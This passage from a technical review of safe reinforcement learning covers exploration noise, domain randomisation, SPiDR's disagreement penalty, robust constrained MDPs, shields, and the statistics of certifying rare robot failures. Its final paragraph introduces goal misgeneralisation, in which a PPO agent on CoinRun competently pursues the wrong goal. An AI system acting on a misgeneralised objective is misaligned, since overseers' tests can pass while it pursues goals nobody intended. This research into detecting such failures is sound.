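Mild noise made little difference. At a noise level of 0.10, reward clearly dropped, but the rise in falls could be due to chance (a simple t-test gives p ≈ 0.09). At 0.20, the robot fell about once every 4,800 steps, ten times as often as without noise, and earned less than half as much reward.

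The noise also disturbed the recovery policy, whose actions were about as small as the noise at its highest level. Some of the extra falls may therefore have come from less reliable recovery rather than worse learning. Even so, 1,659 falls is well below the 5,505 for plain PPO in a comparable experiment without noise or a recovery policy. The researchers did not test whether policies trained with noise fell less often under changed physics, so the experiment shows only the harm from noise and not any possible benefit.

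Exploration noise can also lead to constraint violations during training. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained Q-learning and SARSA on three grids with a moving obstacle. With 20% random exploration, 13% to 29% of Q-learning's training episodes ended in a collision, compared with 9% to 17% of SARSA's. SARSA collided less often on every grid, just as it fell less often on the cliff.

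They then added a classifier that recognised states in which a collision could occur within two steps. In those states the agent stopped exploring and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. Collision rates fell to between 3% and 6% for Q-learning and between 1% and 3% for SARSA, and the agents reached the goal more often on all three grids. This caution applied only near the obstacle, whereas strong noise affects every step. The classifier first had to learn in a practice grid with 60% random exploration, where collisions were harmless.

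Preventing violations can also make learning harder. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) notes that violations during training let agents using Lagrangian methods explore more and find behaviour with a higher return.

### Direct tests with PPO are very scarce

None of the studies described here includes the comparison outlined earlier between PPO-Lagrangian trained with and without noise. Each of the closest studies differs from it in an important way.

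Liu and colleagues came nearest to testing this. They trained one version of PPO-Lagrangian with random noise and one without, then compared their constraint costs under several disturbances. The results were mixed, and the noise affected only the observations, not the actions or the physics. *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEVs under Observational Noise* (2024) also trains PPO-Lagrangian with noisy observations, to manage fuel use in hybrid vehicles. It increases the noise gradually and trains the value networks on the noise-free states.

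GS and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian under action noise but trained it without any. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) tested a constrained policy-gradient method on a navigation task in which the agent's moves became less reliable, a form of action randomisation. Training improved both reward and constraint results over a wide range of these changes, but it used an adversary that altered the dynamics, and the algorithm was not PPO.

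The best PPO evidence on dynamics noise is still Cha and colleagues' humanoid robot study, but it had no cost budget and no comparison with training in unperturbed physics.

*SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small free-flying spacecraft, compares training with and without randomised physics. It trained PPO and SAC either with normal physics or with random variations in thrust and outside forces, using five seeds for each. It then tested every policy under changed thrust, changed outside forces, and both together. PPO succeeded in every test episode with either kind of training, so the tests were too easy to reveal any benefit. For SAC, randomised training raised the success rate under combined changes from 88.0% to 96.6%. The tests measured task success and did not count constraint violations.

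The clearest reductions in failures come from off-policy algorithms, including the SAC policies that Massiani and colleagues trained with an entropy reward and no added noise. Domain randomisation does not guarantee safety, whichever algorithm is used. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy for the randomised simulators violates the constraint in a real system that differs only slightly from them.

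## Why can a policy be safe in simulation and unsafe in the real system?

Engineers who combine domain randomisation with a cost budget usually have the training algorithm solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_r^{\xi}(\pi)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d.$$

Here $J_r^{\xi}$ and $J_C^{\xi}$ are the expected return and cost in the simulator with physical parameters $\xi$. The budget limits the average cost over all simulated worlds, but the robot will work in only one real world, where the cost can be higher for two reasons.

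A policy can satisfy a safety constraint on average across simulated worlds and still exceed the limit in one of them. Suppose a car trains in ten equally likely worlds and has a safety cost of 10 in nine of them and 150 in the tenth, where its tyres are worn. The average is 24, within a budget of 25. If the real car has worn tyres, its cost is six times the budget. Longer training would not fix this, because the policy already satisfies the constraint on average cost.

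The real system may also fall outside the range of simulated worlds. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that trained with randomised friction but without slopes. On a real incline, it fell in some trials and succeeded in others. Widening the range does not help if the simulator leaves out the relevant physics. In *SPiDR*, Yarden As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with SAC, using physics that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it with physics that included them. They widened the range of a throttle parameter in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the car still broke its constraint.

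### A counterexample with three states

In the earlier example from *SPiDR*, every simulator is almost correct. An agent starts in state $s_0$ and chooses action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Either action takes it at random to $s_1$ or $s_2$, where it stays forever. Each step in $s_1$ gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while $s_2$ gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reaches $s_1$ receives a total discounted reward of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ and incurs the same total cost.

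The proof works for any error $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numbers are as follows.

| Action | Chance of $s_1$, simulated | Cost, simulated | Chance of $s_1$, real | Cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The budget is 5.4. In simulation, $a_1$ earns more reward than $a_2$ and exactly meets the budget, so the best policy always takes $a_1$. In the real system, this policy has a cost of 6.3, which is 17% over budget. Averaging does not cause this excess, since all the simulators have the same probabilities.

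The simulators are close to reality in Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie at positions 1 and 2, so moving a probability of 0.1 from one to the other gives a distance of 0.1. A more accurate simulator would reduce the violation, which is $9\varepsilon$, but would not remove it, because the policy already uses its whole budget in simulation.

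Training with a budget of 4.5 would solve this example by making the agent choose $a_2$. This works because the simulators underestimate the cost of both actions by the same 0.9. A simulator of a real robot may instead be accurate when the robot moves slowly and badly wrong when it moves fast.

### How SPiDR adds caution where simulators disagree

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on the real cost. Let $D_\xi(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator $\xi$ and the next state in reality. Let $L_C$ be the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. Then the real cost $J_C^{*}$ satisfies

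$$J_C^{*}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t}\cdot\gamma L_C\, D_\xi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The second term adds up the simulator's errors in the states the policy visits. In the three-state example, the simulator has an error of 0.1 at the first step and none afterwards. The future cost is 10 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$, and the two states are one unit apart, so $L_C = 10$. The second term is therefore $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, and the bound for $a_1$ is 6.3, which equals its real cost.

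If the algorithm added this error term to the cost during training, $a_1$ would appear to cost 6.3 and $a_2$ would appear to cost 5.4. The agent would choose $a_2$ and be safe. But nobody can calculate $D_\xi$ or $L_C$ without data from the real system, so SPiDR replaces the error with something a simulator can measure:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a).$$

To compute $v$, several simulators with independently drawn parameters each predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm then sums the variances of their predictions over all components of the state. The weight $\kappa$ scales the penalty for this disagreement. The episode continues in a single simulator. Suppose the predicted positions of a car have a standard deviation of 1 mm when it drives slowly and 10 cm when it takes a bend at speed. The variance, and therefore the penalty, is 10,000 times as large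 in the bend.

SPiDR changes only the recorded cost, so it works with ordinary constrained algorithms, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In tests on three simulated robots, predictions from eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using as many as 32 made training only slightly longer.

### What the guarantee assumes

With the exact error term, a policy that meets the stricter budget in simulation also meets the real budget on average. This requires that such a policy exists, that training finds it, and that the expected future cost changes gradually from state to state. Near a cliff, where a few centimetres separate a safe state from a fatal one, $L_C$ can be so large that no useful policy meets the stricter budget.

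Replacing the exact error with disagreement requires further assumptions. The state space must be bounded, and the simulators' predictions must always have some minimum spread. The real dynamics and each simulator must also be close to the average of all the simulators in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that the randomised simulators never produce, so the assumption excludes the most serious kind of mismatch.

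Simulators can also all give the same wrong result. In the three-state example they are identical, so the variance reflects only the randomness of each transition. It averages 0.24 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one. A weight of exactly 3.6 still makes the agent choose $a_2$ every time. With a smaller weight the agent would sometimes take $a_1$, and with a larger one neither action would meet the budget. The right weight depends on the gap between simulation and reality, which the method was supposed to work without knowing.

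### Trials on a race car and a walking robot

Yarden As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two real machines. One was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to walk and turn on command. It received a cost of 1 at every time step when any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the robot's legs could collide.

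The main trials used SAC, with five runs for each policy on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines, while ordinary domain randomisation greatly exceeded it, although it had met the constraint in simulation. SPiDR's extra caution did not reduce performance much. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR did better because the faster policies from ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the goal.

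A repeat of the Go1 experiment used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the real robot. This is direct evidence that randomised physics alone may not be enough for PPO under a cost budget. The comparison did not include PPO trained in a single simulator, so it does not show whether randomisation made PPO safer.

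Another PPO test, on a simulated cart-pole, used the Sauté method, which tracks how much of the budget remains. With domain randomisation but no disagreement penalty, the policy again broke the constraint. A large enough penalty weight prevented this with only a small loss of reward.

Training policies in simulation with tighter budgets of 7.5 and 0 lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the original limit. With a budget of 0, training failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. This matters for the comparison proposed earlier between noisy training and a tighter budget, since a very tight budget can fail simply because the algorithm can't solve the problem.

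The paper uses "zero-shot" to mean transfer without any real-world training, but the trials still rely on some real-world data. The recommended procedure is to start with a large weight $\kappa$ and lower it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting weight is large enough, and choosing it requires some knowledge of how inaccurate the simulator is.

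### Planning for the worst case

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces both averages with worst cases:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_r^{p}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_C^{p}(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of possible transition models. A car trained this way would have to meet its budget with worn tyres too. The guarantee covers every model in $\mathcal{P}$ and none outside it, so averaging can no longer hide a bad world, but an engineer can still choose a set that leaves out the real one.

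Most methods assume "rectangularity" to make the worst case computable, meaning that the worst transition can be chosen separately for each state and action. The resulting worst case can be physically impossible, such as a robot that is heavy whenever it speeds up and light whenever it brakes.

In the three-state example, the result depends on where $\mathcal{P}$ allows errors. If it allows an error of 0.1 only at the first choice, the worst-case costs are 6.3 and 5.4, and the agent correctly chooses $a_2$. If it allows the same error in every state, the worst model also moves the agent from $s_2$ to $s_1$ with probability 0.1 at each step. The cost of $a_2$ then rises to 7.1, and no policy meets the budget, even though one is safe in the real system.

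Training is also harder, because the environment that is worst for the reward may not be the one that is worst for the cost. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use policy-gradient techniques to train a policy and an adversarial transition model against each other. They report that their method does significantly better than baseline algorithms in robustness tests. Like PPO-Lagrangian, it uses a Lagrange multiplier. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) addresses problems without strong duality, the property that lets a well-chosen penalty reproduce the solution of the constrained problem.

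### Imagined disturbances

Two methods collect data in one ordinary environment and disturb the recorded transitions when the algorithm estimates future reward and cost. This removes the need for many simulators or a live adversary.

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* defines $\mathcal{P}$ as all transition models within a chosen distance of the training environment. It proves that the worst case over this set is equivalent to shifting the recorded next states in the most harmful way. One neural network learns shifts that raise future cost, and another learns shifts that lower future reward. In the experiments, the shifts averaged 2% of each change in state. For example, if a robot moved 10 cm towards a hazard, the cost might be estimated as if the robot had moved 10.2 cm.

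The guarantee covers average cost in every model within the chosen distance. The proof requires that the value functions have no jumps of certain kinds and that a worst-case shift exists, which it does if the states are confined to a bounded, closed region. The engineer must also choose the distance, and a large one makes the policy too cautious.

Queeney and Benosman's RAMU method is less pessimistic. It draws five random disturbances for each recorded transition, each changing the movement by up to 20% in either direction. It then ranks the five resulting cost estimates and gives the highest ones more weight. In the experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the estimates are 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10, the plain average is 16 and the weighted average is about 21.5.

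Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst reweighting of the disturbance distribution, within limits set by the weights. Training needs no adversary, but the guarantee is weaker than one for the single worst model and depends on how well the chosen disturbances represent reality.

Both studies used five tasks from the Real-World RL suite, with a budget of 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000 and five seeds for each method. They trained all the policies with MPO, an off-policy algorithm, and CRPO, a rule that switches from raising reward to lowering cost whenever the cost is over budget. The table shows how often policies met the constraint when the physics changed. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary constrained training.

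| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, different property from the test | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, same property as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial actions on 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
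| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial actions on 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Well-matched domain randomisation earned the most reward but was less safe than the methods that gave extra weight to bad outcomes.

The most relevant result for noise in training comes from the plain-average version of RAMU. It uses random disturbances in the value estimates, with no adversary and no extra weight on bad outcomes, yet it raised the share of safe tests from 51% to 74%. Giving bad outcomes extra weight added only 6 percentage points. The disturbances are proportional to the size of each movement, so they may favour gentler behaviour, as the unreliable motor did for the balancing robot.

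Adversarial actions, the replacement form of action-robust training with an opponent that maximises cost, gave the highest share of safe tests. On the four-legged robot, however, they caused the highest training cost of any method, because the opponent's interventions were carried out during training. Optimal transport perturbations had the lowest training cost, because their disturbances exist only in the calculations.

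These results may not carry over to PPO, because both methods change how an off-policy algorithm estimates the value of actions, while PPO computes its advantages from the episodes it has just run. Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to PPO by using the worst value near each next state, but they measured only return.

Success in simulated tests also did not guarantee success on hardware. On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison was uneven because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, while SPiDR trained with randomised physics. Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining RAMU with domain randomisation.

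### Checking a policy after training

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy in the real system. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy on data from an older, safe policy already running there. It weights those data by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, relative to the old one. If the old policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time, the costs that follow the shortcut count double.

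Dejavu then computes an upper confidence limit on the new policy's average cost and approves the policy only if this limit is within budget. A poor simulator can produce candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The method also limits the chance of ever approving an unsafe policy. If that chance is capped at 5%, the simplest version allots 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third, so the total never exceeds 5% however many tests follow.

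The method needs a safe policy to start from, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The weights multiply over an episode, so if the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight reaches 38. The proof requires a known upper limit on these weights. The old policy must also keep some randomness, because a policy that always takes its most likely action produces no data about the alternatives.

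While the robot is running, a safety filter, or shield, blocks or replaces actions that look dangerous. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that adapts to physical properties the robot cannot measure directly, such as friction. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and continually refits the weights to recent movements. The policy also receives these weights, so it can adjust its behaviour without retraining.

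The shield adds a safety margin based on its own past errors. Suppose it has recorded 99 prediction errors, and the margin should be smaller than the next error at most 5% of the time. The shield then uses the 95th smallest error as its margin. If that error is 8 cm, it rejects any action that it predicts would bring the robot within 8 cm of a hazard. This calculation assumes that past and future errors follow the same pattern, so the shield uses an adaptive version that changes the margin as conditions change. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, some with physical properties outside the training range, the method balanced return and safety better than the alternatives and took slightly more computing time.

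Other filters prepare for the worst case instead of estimating the current conditions. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates a contest between the robot and an adversary trained to cause failures, and blocks actions that would lead to a failure. The filter worked on two real four-legged robots while people tugged at them and on terrain that the simulator did not include.

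The policy can also continue to learn after deployment. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, first trained a robot arm's policy in simulations with widely varied joint properties and then adapted it to particular conditions. During adaptation they cut the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value and penalised changes to the network weights that had mattered most in the varied simulations. The policy could then specialise without losing its general skills. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proposes adjusting the policy's level of caution during deployment, so that the robot doesn't always have to act as if it were in the worst simulated world.

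## How much does a passed noise test prove?

A company that buys a robot's controller often can't inspect or retrain it, so it has to rely on tests. GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for this situation. The tester sends observations to the policy, receives actions, and counts failed episodes while noise disturbs the observations, the actions or both. The policy passes if its failure rate is at most 5%, with 90% confidence.

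They tested PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. (TRPO is a forerunner of PPO that explicitly limits the size of each policy update.) In PointGoal and CarGoal, a small robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In AntVelocity, a four-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. The results show how much a test's outcome depends on the kind of noise it uses. They can't show whether training with added noise helps, because none of the policies trained with it.

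### The choice of test noise

The table shows the results for PointGoal, with Gaussian noise at 10% of the range of each action or observation. Each row covers 10,000 episodes per algorithm. "Either" is less than the sum of the other two columns because some episodes fail in both ways.

| Test noise | PPO: task failed | PPO: over budget | PPO: either | PPO-Lagrangian: task failed | PPO-Lagrangian: over budget | PPO-Lagrangian: either |
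|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Actions | 0.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Observations | 30.9% | 23.2% | 45.8% | 75.0% | 16.6% | 78.6% |
| Both | 33.8% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 74.8% | 17.2% | 78.7% |

Action noise barely changed either policy's failure rate, but noisy observations raised PPO's more than fourfold and PPO-Lagrangian's tenfold. Someone who tested only action noise would wrongly conclude that both policies cope well with noise in general.

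Action noise barely affected these policies even though they had not been trained with it, so the same result after noisy training would not show that the training had helped.

The effect of noise also depends on the robot's body. A robot on wheels can correct a bad push at the next step, but the four-legged robot has to keep its balance. On AntVelocity, the same level of action noise raised PPO-Lagrangian's task failures from 1.6% to 76.7%.

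### When a failure looks like safety

On the other two tasks, noise sometimes made the safety record look better. The table compares tests without noise to tests with 10% observation noise.

| Task | Algorithm | Task failed, no noise | Task failed, noise | Over budget, no noise | Over budget, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 80.7% | 19.5% | 13.8% |
| CarGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 87.8% | 3.7% | 20.4% |
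| AntVelocity | PPO | 15.6% | 86.0% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| AntVelocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 64.1% | 79.7% | 0.0% |

On CarGoal, noise cut PPO's safety violations by almost a third, but the car usually failed to reach its goal. The share of episodes in which it reached the goal and stayed within budget fell from 80.5% to 16.3%. Counting violations only in successful episodes doesn't correct for these failures. The violation rate in those episodes was about 16%, still lower than without noise, perhaps because the car now succeeded mainly in the easiest layouts.

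AntVelocity is a more extreme case. An episode breaks the budget only if the robot spends more than 100 steps above the speed limit, so a robot that can't run properly never breaks it.

PPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal shows the opposite. Noisy observations made it fail at the task and raised its violation rate more than fivefold, above PPO's, so training with a cost penalty no longer made it safer than PPO.

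A combined failure rate of 80% could come from a car that stands still or from one that drives through hazards, so readers also need the two separate failure rates to tell which happened.

Even without noise, a policy can also have a low cost because it does very little. On a simulated racing task in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, two PPO-Lagrangian policies had an average cost of 10.7 in testing, compared with 291 for plain PPO, but their cars hardly moved.

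### What the number of episodes can prove

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet of robots running 10,000 episodes a day would fail about three times a day.

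A tester needs about three million episodes without a failure to show that failures happen at most once in a million episodes. At 20 seconds per episode, a single real robot would have to run for almost two years without a break.

When some episodes fail, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which applies the same reasoning to the exact probability of seeing so few failures. The required number of episodes grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit of 5%, the tester needs 45 episodes if none fail, 306 if 10 fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.4%.

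Testing at several noise levels requires a correction. With nine levels and a 10% chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error could be $1-0.9^9$, or 61%. GS and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 10% among the nine levels, a method called the Bonferroni correction.

Developers can cause a similar problem by testing many policies and keeping one that passes. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 10% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes at a time to select a version of each policy, then tests the selected version on 1,000 more.

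A pass or fail result can also obscure how close a policy is to the limit. On CarGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian failed the test without noise, with an observed failure rate of 4.60% and an upper bound of 5.10%. It passed with 10% Gaussian action noise, with an observed rate of 4.35% and an upper bound of 4.84%. The difference between the observed rates could easily be chance, but the upper bounds fell on either side of the limit.

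All of this assumes that the episodes are independent, but software can break that assumption. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* found that a driving simulator kept some of its internal state from one episode to the next, so each result depended partly on the episodes before it. The final tests used a new simulator for every episode.

A bell curve fitted to the mean and standard deviation of the cost can greatly underestimate the chance of exceeding a limit, so it is not a safe substitute for a large test. Suppose an episode normally has a cost of 10, but one in 500 has a cost of 410. The mean is 10.8 and the standard deviation is about 17.9, so a limit of 100 is about five standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve would put the chance of exceeding the limit at about 3 in 10 million, when the true chance is 1 in 500.

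In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) found errors of this kind in trained policies. A bell curve understated the violation rate by a factor of about 30,000 on a version of PointGoal and about two million on a running task. Their training method uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance. It bounds the chance of exceeding the mean by $z$ standard deviations at $1/(1+z^2)$, or about 4% for $z = 5$.

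### A valid bound that says almost nothing

GS and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on each policy's average reward. For PPO on PointGoal with 5% action noise, the measured average is 26 and the lower bound is −274.

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the return of every episode lies between $a$ and $b$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true average is at least

$$\hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

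where $\hat\mu$ is the measured average. Dividing the 10% error among nine noise levels gives $\delta = 0.1/9$, and with $N = 10{,}000$ the square root is 0.015. The gap between 26 and −274 is 300, which implies that the calculation allowed for returns spread over a range of $300/0.015 = 20{,}000$.

The PointGoal averages in the study all lie between 0 and 30, so the range between the bounds is far wider than the task seems to need. With noise in both actions and observations, PPO's average reward fell to 2, but the lower bound only moved from −274 to −298. A tester who saw only the bounds could hardly tell whether a policy works.

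Running more episodes is an inefficient way to reduce the gap, because the gap shrinks only with the square root of $N$. Reducing it from 300 to 1 would take 90,000 times as many episodes, or 900 million. Establishing a narrower range of returns would work much better. If the tester could show that returns always lie within a range of 100, the gap would be 1.5 with the existing data. On AntVelocity, the same gap of 300 is tolerable because TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward without noise is 2,863.

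### Would another training run pass?

The confidence bound applies only to the tested policy. That is enough for a buyer who receives that exact policy, but not for a researcher comparing algorithms or kinds of training noise, because GS and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, as did Zubia and colleagues.

Differences between seeds can be large. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* trained ten PPO-Lagrangian policies on a difficult driving task and tested each for 50 episodes. On average, 31.6% of episodes ended in a catastrophe, which the study defines as a cost of more than four times the budget. The standard deviation between policies was 12.2 percentage points. With only 50 episodes per policy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Subtracting that variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 10 points between the policies themselves.

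Reusing a seed does not always reproduce the result. In the same study, two groups of policies with the same configuration and the same four seeds still differed by 11.5 percentage points.

Tangri and Calliess trained 30 policies with each method and required that at most 2% of a policy's episodes exceed the cost limit. One baseline was a PPO method with a Lagrange multiplier that limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. On PointGoal, only 47% of its policies met the requirement, so an experiment with a single seed would have had a roughly even chance of passing. Their own method, which extends CPO, met the requirement in 87% of runs but earned less reward.

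A good average reward doesn't show that policies trained with different seeds are equally safe. *PPO-EAL* (2026), which tests a constrained version of PPO for robots, reports that reward generally stayed high across five seeds while several policies broke the limit on motor torque. A variant with a momentum term was more consistent.

The formula for episodes without a failure also works for training runs. If ten runs all produce safe policies, the share of unsafe runs could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 safe runs the bound is about 10%, and after a single safe run it is 95%. Testing the policy from that single run for a million more episodes would not lower the bound. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports the lowest safety rate among its ten seeds as well as the average, so readers can see an occasional bad run.

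### Changes that the test did not include

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. GS and colleagues demonstrate this on CarGoal, where they changed the robot's physics and the layout of its surroundings in separate tests.

When mass and friction varied between 0.75 and 1.25 times normal, PPO exceeded its budget in 18% to 22% of episodes, close to the 19.5% under normal conditions. When the layout changed, the rate rose to 91% for the change labelled "mild" and 68% for the one labelled "hard". PPO still reached the goal in every episode, but it was far less safe, and none of the tests with altered physics had revealed this risk.

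By contrast, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in only 1.5% of episodes under the mild layout change, fewer than before, but its task failures rose from 10% to 62%.

The "mild" change did more harm to both policies than the "hard" one, so passing a test that looks difficult does not guarantee passing one that looks easier.

### Random testing against directed search

Even within the tested conditions, random episodes can miss a rare but repeatable failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After just under 300,000 training episodes with D4PG, an off-policy algorithm, the typical finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test with as many episodes as training would have had about a 7% chance of producing no falls.

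Their alternative is to search for starting positions that are likely to cause a fall. The finished policy fails too rarely to show which positions are dangerous, but earlier versions failed often during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records from those versions to predict the risk of a fall from each starting position. The search draws many positions at random, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy falls.

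| Task | Typical episodes to the first failure, random test | Typical episodes, directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (on-policy actor-critic) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid (D4PG) | 110,000 | 33 |

On the humanoid, this cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, was less reliable because the policy had sometimes learned to handle those positions while still failing from others.

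A directed search finds failures but doesn't by itself show how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose one starting position in 1,000 is risky, and the robot falls in 10% of episodes that start from risky positions and never in the others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester starts half of all episodes from risky positions, about one episode in 20 ends in a fall. Risky positions are now 500 times as common as normal, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimate is again 1 in 10,000. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000.

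The difference affects which policy a developer would choose. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the test could not rank them. The policy selected using the directed method was more than three times as reliable as a random pick from that group.

The search depends on weaker versions of the policy failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished policy has a new weakness, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits this risk by drawing some of the tests from the ordinary test distribution. If half are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above two, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate.

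Failures are also scarce in more recent work on robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated episodes. Collecting 100 failures by random testing would take about 280,000 episodes. At the same rate, 50 trials on a real robot would produce 0.02 failures on average, so the study uses importance sampling too. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) instead steers a generative model towards test cases with a high danger score. It proves that this makes failures more likely to appear if the score tends to be higher for failures than for other cases.

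Passing an adversarial test proves little if the attack is weak. CORE-RL includes a bounded "adversarial" disturbance, but even its highest setting left PPO's failure rate on PointGoal almost unchanged, at 10.8%. Ordinary random noise of 5% in the observations raised the rate to 29%.

Rare failures matter even if their current rate is acceptable, because the rate depends on how often the robot encounters dangerous conditions. If a risky starting position is 1,000 times as common in a new warehouse, a fall that happened once in 110,000 episodes could happen once in 110.

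### A competent policy with the wrong goal

Noise tests mostly measure whether a policy can still do what it learned to do, and they may not reveal that it learned the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with PPO on CoinRun, a video game where the agent must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

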